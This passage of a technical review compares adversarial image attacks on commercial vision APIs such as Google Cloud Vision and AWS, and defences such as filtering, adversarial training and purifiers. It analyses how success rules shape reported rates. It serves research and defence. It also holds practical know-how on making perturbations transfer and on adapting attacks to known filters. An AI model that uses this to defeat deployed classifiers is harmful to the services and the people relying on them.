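- If success means that a chosen wrong label appears anywhere in the answer, an attack aiming for "sphere" would have succeeded without changing a pixel.

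Goodman's escape rate for FFL-PGD follows the first rule. Mao and colleagues use the third, which is the hardest for the attacker to satisfy. For each class and service, they listed the acceptable labels among those the service gave to unaltered photographs. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). The threshold is lower for the two Chinese services because they give many labels low scores.

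Both choices can bias the result. The attack looks stronger than it is if the list leaves out acceptable labels, and weaker if the list is too generous. The list for baseball, for instance, includes "sports". Because of the threshold, an image counts as misclassified if Google's only acceptable label falls from 55% to 45%, even if that label is still the service's first choice.

### Nine attacks on four services

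Mao and colleagues tested nine attacks that work from the classifier's output and have no feature loss. They varied the surrogate's architecture, depth and training to get 180 settings. In each setting they used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which made 36,000 adversarial images in total. Attacks with a pixel budget could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 brightness levels.

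The table gives averages over the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column counts images to which the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | No acceptable label left | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun returned the surrogate's wrong label more often than it lost the right one. This is possible because one answer can contain both.

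These averages are for an attacker who picks a setting at random, and they include some weak attacks. Three of the nine attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so they have little effect on other models. Adding the service and attack effects from the study's regression gives a rough rate for each combination: about 30% on Google and 14% on AWS for FGSM, the one-step attack, and about 18% on Google and 2% on AWS for DeepFool.

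An 18% rate for almost invisible changes is suspicious. As with Microsoft's rate in Goodman's test, part of Google's 23.2% may be ordinary error on images that the service would have got wrong anyway. But Mao and colleagues describe the four services' accuracy on unaltered images as similar, which suggests that Google's ordinary error rate is not much higher than the others'. Subtracting each service's errors on the original 200 photographs would show how much of its rate came from the alterations. Mao and colleagues also warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the classes, label lists and thresholds.

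In a second task, the services classified faces as male or female, so no list of acceptable labels was needed. Google did not offer this function. Average success rates for the attack ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and on whether male faces were classified as female or the reverse. A strict success rule therefore does not fully explain the low averages in the main test.

### Why one step beat ten

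On the commercial services, the one-step attack FGSM beat the iterative attack PGD by about 7 percentage points, although attacks with many steps usually do better on the surrogate. Another one-step attack, which pushes the image towards the surrogate's least likely class, beat its own iterative version by a similar margin. Mao and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely too much on details of the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original image is most likely to carry over to other models.

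Their data also support the simpler explanation that FGSM usually changes the picture more than PGD does at the same ℓ∞ budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD's steps can partly cancel. Across the attacks, success correlated at more than 0.8 with the ℓ2 length of the perturbation and at most 0.41 with its ℓ∞ size. Once they removed the part of the ℓ∞ size that the ℓ2 length predicts, the remainder's correlation with success was slightly below zero.

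To test this directly, they changed every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random. They drew up to 1,000 such patterns for each photograph and stopped when one fooled the surrogate. This attack uses no gradients, yet it reached 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. On all four services, those rates are higher than the regression's estimates for FGSM with a ResNet surrogate.

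Gradients were still useful with a better surrogate. In a separate regression for VGG networks, the estimate for FGSM with VGG-16 is about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS. But the random patterns were a hard baseline to beat, as Goodman and Wei's noise was for FFL-PGD. Before clipping, the patterns have a PSNR of 20 dB, the lowest value Goodman considered acceptable. Mao and colleagues concede that mild noise was visible at this budget and call their experiments a stress test.

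The study also bears on FFL-PGD's choice of the confidence setting $\kappa$. In a Carlini–Wagner attack, $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong label's raw score must lead the other labels' scores. A larger $\kappa$ often did not help. With one surrogate, the attack finished fewer adversarial images when $\kappa$ was raised from 60 to 200, and those images did no better on AWS. The lead in raw scores is a poor measure of confidence because scaling up a network's weights increases it without changing any label. The lead in probability predicted success much better.

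The second choice is a pretrained surrogate with frozen feature layers. The pretrained ResNets in the object test were built this way, with only the last layer retrained. They did about 2 points worse than ResNets trained from scratch at causing misclassification, and about 2 points better at making the target classifier repeat the surrogate's particular mistake. These attacks used class losses, and an attack that uses a feature loss might benefit more from pretrained features. Still, this result doesn't support the idea that pretrained features are enough to make an untargeted attack transfer.

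Depth hardly mattered among the ResNets, but VGG-16 did about 8 points better than both shallower and deeper VGG networks. No architecture family was consistently best, and Mao and colleagues conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

### A feature loss on Google Cloud Vision

Dispersion Reduction, the attack that flattens a feature map, has no class loss, so its test on Google's service is the most direct commercial evidence that a loss on deep features works. Lu and colleagues attacked a middle layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-152, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels, and used 100 images for each task. They treated the service's answers on the unaltered images as correct, so accuracy starts at 100% and any change in the top label counts as an error.

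| Surrogate | Attack | Label accuracy | Explicit-content accuracy | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Class loss with momentum | 41% | 62% | 15.9% |
| VGG-16 | Same, with random resizing | 39% | 57% | 16.1% |
| VGG-16 | Dispersion Reduction | 23% | 35% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-152 | Class loss with momentum | 37% | 61% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Same, with random resizing | 49% | 60% | 15.1% |
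| ResNet-152 | Dispersion Reduction | 25% | 31% | 9.5% |

Dispersion Reduction, which uses a feature loss, did better than both class-loss attacks in every column except text location with ResNet-152, where it did no better than the attack with random resizing. For labels, it beat the better of the two by 16 points with VGG-16 and 12 points with ResNet-152. With 100 images, the first gap is about two and a half standard errors and the second a little under two, so the agreement across surrogates and tasks is more persuasive than either gap alone. The results for explicit content and text are more unusual because both surrogates were trained only to name objects.

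Besides their losses, the methods differed in how they were optimised. Dispersion Reduction used Adam, while the others used sign-gradient steps and ran for 20 iterations. In tests on public object detectors, giving the other methods 100 steps of a larger size made them much stronger, and sometimes as strong as Dispersion Reduction. Dispersion Reduction still did better in 36 of 42 comparisons on detectors and pixel-labelling networks, so its advantage at Google is unlikely to come entirely from the settings. The Google comparison also did not include plain noise, which matters because Goodman and Wei could fool that service with noise alone.

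### Changing the surrogate's style features

StyLess affects features in another way. Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, keep a class loss but compute it on altered versions of the surrogate. They treat an image's style, meaning its colours, textures and lighting, as something that a transferable attack should not depend on. In a neural network, much of this information appears in the average and spread of each filter's responses. StyLess replaces both at an early layer:

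$$z' = \sigma\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\mu$$

Here $z$ is one filter's grid of responses, $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the new mean and standard deviation. If a grid has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new values are 1 and 0.5, a response of 4 becomes 2. The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, but the level and contrast of its responses have changed.

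At each step, the attack adds the gradients from ten such altered surrogates to the gradient from the original surrogate. The ten added gradients contribute less to a perturbation that works only with the original style statistics. StyLess therefore tries to make the perturbation independent of low-level features, but its loss doesn't keep the image's own colours or textures unchanged. The loss has neither the high-level term nor the low-level term of the general objective.

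A strong combination of earlier methods changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 75.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. Adding StyLess raised this to 85.2%. With this many images, the gap is more than five standard errors, so it is not plausibly due to chance. StyLess also computes ten extra gradients per step, which may account for some of the improvement.

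### Tests with a chosen wrong label

Researchers used three other attacks to try to make Google's service return a particular wrong label. None of these attacks has a loss that measures change in deep features, but they show what class-based attacks can achieve on the service that feature attacks have targeted most often.

The first, RAP, looks for an adversarial image that still works when someone disturbs it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, write the problem as

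$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_n} L(\theta,\,x'+n,\,c)$$

where $c$ is the chosen label and $n$ is a second perturbation that tries to undo the attack. The attacker finds the most damaging $n$, then improves $x'$ with that disturbance in place, and repeats. An image that survives such disturbances should also be less sensitive to the differences between the surrogate and the target.

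*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) describes M3D, which trains a generator against two surrogate models. It trains the surrogates to disagree about the generator's images while staying accurate on ordinary ones, and trains the generator to make both surrogates give the chosen label. A perturbation that fools both despite this training depends less on one network's decision boundary.

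The third attack, *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), is based on the observation that different networks rely on different parts of a picture to recognize the same object. It divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step it picks nine, places each on a blank background, and attacks all nine together with the whole image. This is meant to plant evidence for the chosen label all over the picture, so that some of it falls in the parts the target network relies on.

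All three tests used a budget of 16 and counted a success if the chosen label, or a similar one, appeared anywhere in the service's answer. RAP raised the success rate from 46.4% to 68.4% on 500 images. On 100 images, the block method raised the success rate of a simple attack from 6% to 11% and that of a stronger attack from 26% to 47%. Of these last two gains, only the simple attack's could easily be chance.

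M3D's results show how much the list of similar labels can matter:

| Chosen label | M3D | Earlier generator (TTP) | What the service could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 61% | 25% | "Dog" or "companion dog" |
| Street sign | 47% | 26% | The label itself or "signage" |
| Goose | 37% | 4% | The label itself or its plural |
| Grey owl | 24% | 0% | "Owl" or either of two named kinds of owl |
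| Parachute | 23% | 4% | Only the label itself |

Both generators scored highest on the two targets whose accepted labels were the most general. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a random sample of its photographs would often get the label "dog" without any attack. The table has no rate for unaltered images, which makes the 61% for "bulldog" hard to interpret. M3D's lead over TTP, which ranges from 19 to 36 points, is more reliable because the same scoring rule applied to both generators.

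Of the attacks in these targeted tests, TTP is the closest to a feature attack. According to *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, it trains its generator to match the distribution of the chosen class in the surrogate's latent space, or internal representation. TTP performed poorly, which is one reason to doubt that matching features is enough to make a commercial service return a particular label.

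On public networks, Qin and colleagues also compared RAP with the Intermediate Level Attack, which does have a feature loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, the feature attack caused a wrong label on 95.0% of images but the chosen label on only 2.8%. RAP, combined with momentum and random resizing, reached 99.9% and 75.1%. The comparison is uneven because RAP was combined with additional techniques, but the gap between the feature attack's two rates agrees with what Inkawhich and colleagues found on ImageNet.

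### Most public networks are easier targets

Most of these studies also tested their attacks on ordinary, undefended public networks, and success there was usually higher than on Google's service.

| Attack and goal | Public networks | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods combined, any wrong label | 96.2–99.8% | 75.6% |
| The same with StyLess | 98.2–100% | 85.2% |
| RAP's baseline, chosen label | 3.3–91.4% | 46.4% |
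| RAP, chosen label | 7.4–93.6% | 68.4% |
| M3D, chosen label | 92.4–94.4% | 23–61% |
| Block method with stronger attack, chosen label | 58.3–86.9% | 47% |

The low ends of RAP's two ranges both come from the vision transformer ViT, which was much harder to fool than Google's service. On the five convolutional networks in the same test, the lowest rates were 50.8% for the baseline and 64.1% for RAP.

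For the targeted attacks, the gap between most public networks and Google is probably larger than it looks, because the chosen label had to come first on a public network but only had to appear in a list on Google's service. Tests on public networks can also hide differences between attacks. StyLess added at most about 3 points on these networks, where earlier methods already succeeded on nearly every image, but almost 10 on the commercial service.

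Google's system may be harder to fool because of its architecture, its training data or the way it processes an uploaded image. These tests can't show which explanation is correct, because the researchers saw only the labels the system returned.

### Why the results range from 6% to 100%

The next table compares the commercial tests, including those of FFL-PGD and SSAH. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255, and years are publication years.

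| Attack | Loss on deep features | Service | Year | Images | Budget | Success rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFL-PGD | Yes, with class loss | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Clarifai | 2020 | 100 | Not given | Top label is not "cat" | 88–100% |
| Dispersion Reduction | Yes | Google | 2019 | 100 | 16 | Top label changed | 75–77% |
| SSAH | Yes | Microsoft, Tencent, Baidu | 2022 | 200 | 8 | Any wrong label | 18.7–38.0% |
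| Nine attacks, average | No | Google, Baidu, AWS, Aliyun | 2022 | 200 per setting | 25.5 | No acceptable label left | 6.4–23.2% |
| Random patterns | No | Google, Baidu, AWS, Aliyun | 2022 | Not given | 25.5 | No acceptable label left | 16.5–39.1% |
| StyLess | No | Google | 2023 | 1,000 | 16 | Top label changed | 85.2% |
| RAP | No | Google | 2022 | 500 | 16 | Chosen label in answer | 68.4% |
| M3D | No | Google | 2022 | 100 | 16 | Chosen label in answer | 23–61% |
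| Block method | No | Google | 2025 | 100 | 16 | Chosen label in answer | 11–47% |

Differences in how the studies define success probably explain much of the gap between the success rates in untargeted tests on Google. The three highest rates come from studies that looked only at the top label, and the two lowest from the study that checked every label in the answer for an acceptable one. Nobody has scored the same set of answers under both rules, so the size of the effect is unknown. Mao and colleagues could measure it without sending another image, because they saved the services' responses.

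The choice of attack also affects the results. An average over 162 settings, a third of which use attacks that minimize the perturbation, will be lower than the result of one carefully tuned method. In the regression on object recognition, the service accounted for about 65% of the variation between results and the choice of attack for another 24%. The surrogate's training and depth explained very little.

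A larger budget did not always come with a higher success rate. SSAH fooled Baidu's service on 36.6% of images with a budget of 8, while the nine attacks averaged 19.3% on Baidu with a budget three times as large. However, the tests used different rules, photographs and surrogates. The choice of photographs alone can change the rate, since images that the surrogate misclassified before any perturbation made better adversarial examples on the commercial services too.

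Even studies with the same service, budget and success rule can report very different success rates. The baseline in RAP's test produced the chosen label on 46.4% of images, while the simpler baseline in the block method's test did so on 6%. RAP's baseline ran for twice as many steps and mixed other pictures into the image when computing gradients. The surrogates and photographs also differed, and Google may have changed its service in the three years between the two papers. It is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed without repeating the older attack on the newer service.

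Comparisons within a single study are therefore more useful than the headline rates. The best such evidence for a loss on deep features is that Dispersion Reduction outperformed class-loss attacks at Google with the same images, budget and rule. This result provides little evidence about changing high-level features while preserving low-level ones, because Dispersion Reduction has no low-level term and relies on the pixel budget alone. SSAH is the only attack in the table whose loss contains both a high-level and a low-level term, and its commercial test did not include a version without the low-level term.

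## Defences and what they were tested on

An online service can filter uploaded pictures before classifying them, without changing the classifier. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested this defence against random noise. They set pixel values to 0 or 255 until none of Google's labels fitted the picture, which took 14.25% of the values on average. Google labelled a noisy photograph of a gazelle "Ecosystem" and "Leaf". After an averaging filter removed the noise, Google returned all eight original labels, each within one point of its original confidence. Hosseini and colleagues report that filtering mostly restored the labels of their other images too, but give no rate.

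Random noise of this kind is easy for a defence to handle, since a stray black or white value stands out from its neighbours. The perturbations of FFL-PGD and SSAH are fainter, and are chosen by an attacker rather than at random.

### Why fine grain should be easy to filter

A blur $K$ is a linear operation, so

$$K(x+\delta) = Kx + K\delta$$

and the classifier receives the blurred picture plus the blurred perturbation. Most of a photograph's content lies in gradual changes, so $Kx$ still resembles $x$. SSAH leaves the averages of 2-by-2 blocks almost unchanged, so if the filter keeps only those averages, $K\delta$ is close to zero.

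JPEG compression also removes fine grain, though less predictably. It represents each 8-by-8 block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest. Brightening a block by 4 levels adds 32 to the coarsest pattern, exactly two steps, so the change survives. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 adds about 26 to the finest pattern, which JPEG rounds to zero in a smooth area. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 adds about 53, just over half a step, so JPEG rounds it up to 99 and strengthens the grain. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats helped against FGSM and its iterative version, mainly by suppressing high frequencies.

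The only filter tested in the supplement to *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* is bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale. The paper's attack, SSAH, held up well. But this filter changes each value separately, and SSAH is most likely to be weak against filters that average neighbouring pixels. The supplement doesn't test blurring or JPEG compression.

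*AdvAD* includes a harder test, using randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. At the lightest noise setting, the smoothed classifier got 17.3% of unaltered images wrong and 21.8% of images altered by SSAH. At the heaviest setting, the figures were 46.8% and 46.9%, so the attack added almost no errors, but the noise had made the classifier much less accurate on unaltered images.

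Filtering did much less against SSP, a feature-distance attack by Naseer and colleagues that has no low-level term. With a budget of 16, SSP cut the pixel accuracy of a network that labels street scenes from 79.7% to 32.6%. JPEG at quality 20 raised this only to 35.5%, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered scenes to 68.8%. A median filter left accuracy on attacked scenes slightly lower than no filter did, at 30.5%. These results are consistent with SSP changing coarse content as well as fine detail.

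### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each training image, the trainer looks for the most damaging altered version within a bound, then adjusts the network's parameters to classify that version correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

PGD usually measures the distance $d$ with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, measures it with LPIPS, which compares images' feature maps, and generates training examples with a fast version of their LPA attack. They tested the resulting classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five attacks not used in the training.

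| Accuracy under | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Small shifts of pixels | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
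| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

The last row counts only images that a classifier got right under every attack. Training on one kind of change protected poorly against some of the others. Perceptual training more than doubled the best previous result on this combined test, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16.5 points, and the classifier still got almost no images right under the full LPA attack.

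None of the five attacks rewards change in deep features. Perceptual training may not protect well against attacks that do, because LPIPS includes deep layers, so an image whose deep features have changed a lot can lie outside the training bound even if it looks unchanged to a person. But a network that has learned to resist small changes may also have deep features that are hard to move. Running FFL-PGD or SSAH on these classifiers would show whether perceptual training protects against such attacks.

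### SSAH against two trained defences

Cheng Luo and colleagues tested SSAH on two defended networks, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels. One was trained with feature scattering. Despite its name, this method perturbs images without using labels to move the network's output scores, rather than its deep features, away from those of the unaltered images. The other was trained with TRADES, which gives up some accuracy on clean images for outputs that stay stable under attack.

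| Attack | Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 74.11% | 84.92% | 56.94% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 60.60% | 25.04% | 81.24% | 48.51% |
| PerC-AL | 89.80% | 74.00% | 84.70% | 56.90% |
| SSAH | 60.43% | 4.85% | 78.68% | 49.23% |

The 4.85% result is a real failure of the defence, and Carlini–Wagner did not come close to it. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks performed equally well. PerC-AL is a weak comparison at such a small pixel budget.

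TRADES does well in this table mostly because these attacks are mild. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a different network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and got the same accuracy on unaltered images, 84.9%. Its accuracy fell to 52.5% under AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks, with the same budget of 8. SSAH's high-level term can reach zero before the label changes, so SSAH was unlikely to find a defended network's worst case.

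The ImageNet results in *AdvAD* also support this. SSAH fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 84.6% of images but an adversarially trained Swin transformer on only 16.8%. AdvAD's own attack fooled the same transformer on 60.2%.

### A cleaner trained on damaged features

Naseer and colleagues turned the feature attack's objective into a defence. Their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a network $P$ that takes in a perturbed image and returns a cleaned one. During training, SSP pushes an image's features in a fixed VGG network as far as it can from the original's, and the purifier learns to bring them back:

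$$L_P = \lambda\,\Delta\big(F(x),F(P(x'))\big) + \gamma\,\lVert P(x')-x\rVert_2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

$F$ gives the VGG features and $\Delta$ is their mean absolute difference. The second term compares pixels. The third comes from a critic network that learns to tell cleaned images from originals, which pushes the purifier to restore fine texture. The weights are $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.005$. Without the feature term, training did not converge to a useful purifier. None of the terms uses labels, so the same purifier can protect a classifier or an object detector.

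NRP, placed in front of a classifier already trained to resist attacks, cut the success rate of a strong class-loss transfer attack to 31.9%. The rate was 83.4% with JPEG compression and 82.6% with an earlier denoiser.

*AdvAD* reports SSAH's success rate after images were cleaned by NRP or by a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. SSAH fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image, but on only 25.6% after NRP and 11.0% after diffusion. Some of those remaining errors probably come from the cleaning itself, because AdvAD-X, an attack whose largest change averages about half a brightness level, still succeeded on 13.4% after NRP and 10.2% after diffusion. Compared with those rates, diffusion removed nearly all of SSAH's effect, while NRP left some of it.

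### The Baidu team's advice

*Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, the Baidu team's 2020 paper, also advises cloud services on defence. Goodman and his co-authors recommend blurring each image and adversarial training with PGD. Their table of results covers neither PGD nor FFL-PGD:

| Change to the image | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
|---|---|---|
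| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Removal of colour | 40% | 80% |

The text credits "adversarial training", but the listed training settings are random rotation, greyscale, flips and crops. Two of the four tests therefore use changes that the network was trained on. For the other two, the defence applies a Gaussian blur and a median filter, which are standard ways to reduce noise. The table is reasonable evidence that a service can cope with the simple transformations that had fooled Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, but it gives no evidence about perturbations computed from gradients.

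In the same paper, a Gaussian blur cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 77% to 20%, the largest drop among the seven changes listed, so a service that blurs its input would have to train its classifier on blurred images.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

The Baidu paper cites a 2018 review by Athalye and colleagues of nine published defences. Seven of them worked largely by making gradients useless to the attacker, and improved attacks could get around them. A deployed defence usually stays the same, so attackers can study it and adapt. Testing it against an attacker who knows nothing about it gives only an upper limit on its protection.

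Adapting a feature attack is simple in principle. If the service applies a filter $g$, the attacker replaces $H(x')$ with $H(g(x'))$ and computes the gradient through both $g$ and $H$. If $g$ is a blur, the pixel gradient is blurred too, so neighbouring pixels tend to get the same sign and the perturbation becomes coarse enough to survive the filter. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can run real JPEG compression in the forward pass and use a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

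If a service averages 2-by-2 blocks of pixels, only changes to those averages reach the classifier. SSAH's low-level term penalises those same changes, so the attacker has to weaken the term and accept a more visible change to the image. A filter may therefore make the attack easier to see even if an informed attacker can beat it.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested compression defences against informed attackers using PGD on the class loss. With JPEG compression, a ResNet-50 kept 5.19% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4 levels and 0.24% at 8. Learned compressors that fill in realistic detail did better, keeping about 21% at 8, but the best of them kept only 8% at 16. Räber and colleagues argue that the invented detail obscures the perturbation and keeps the image close to what the classifier saw in training.

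*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar weakness in JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read images. It protected them less when the attacker prepared for a wider range of compression qualities. On 60 web-shop pages with visible perturbations, accuracy was 85% with a diffusion purifier and at most 40% with JPEG, bit-depth reduction or added noise. The attacker had only partial knowledge of the defences, so 85% may be optimistic.

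Naseer and colleagues also tested NRP against an attacker who knew about the defence, trained a similar purifier and used it to craft the attack. This attacker fooled the hardened classifier on 16.1% to 18.8% of images. An attacker who used the same surrogate but ignored the purifier fooled it on 17.8%, so accounting for the purifier made little difference. This may mean that NRP is robust, or that the attacker's purifier was a poor substitute for NRP. The attack also used a class loss rather than the feature distance used to train NRP.

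### Newer feature losses against five defences

The 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues also includes five defences. It uses the same surrogate and budget as in its tests on undefended networks, and does not adapt the attacks to the defences. One of the five, HGD, is a denoiser that, like NRP, learns from a network's high-level features.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | Diffusion |
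|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss, no momentum | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Class loss with momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| FIA | 41.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% | 58.4% | 12.1% |
| BFA | 44.6% | 78.0% | 33.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| P2FA | 43.9% | 66.3% | 32.2% | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| OPS (class loss) | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

The first row is a rough baseline. That attack transfers so poorly that much of its 39.7% against adversarial training probably comes from images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Compared with this baseline, BFA added only about 5 points against adversarial training and 17 against diffusion, but 72 against HGD.

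So the two cleaners that learned from deep features did worst against the newer feature losses. NRP was trained only on perturbations from a plain feature distance in one VGG network, while BFA selects the features it attacks quite differently. NRP did far better in its developers' tests, but there it cleaned images for an already hardened classifier, which may explain some of the better results.

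BFA and P2FA caused the fewest errors when diffusion was the defence, but OPS, which has no feature loss, succeeded against it on 88.9% of images. A defence chosen because it stops attacks on deep features could still fail against an attack that uses a class loss and better-averaged gradients.
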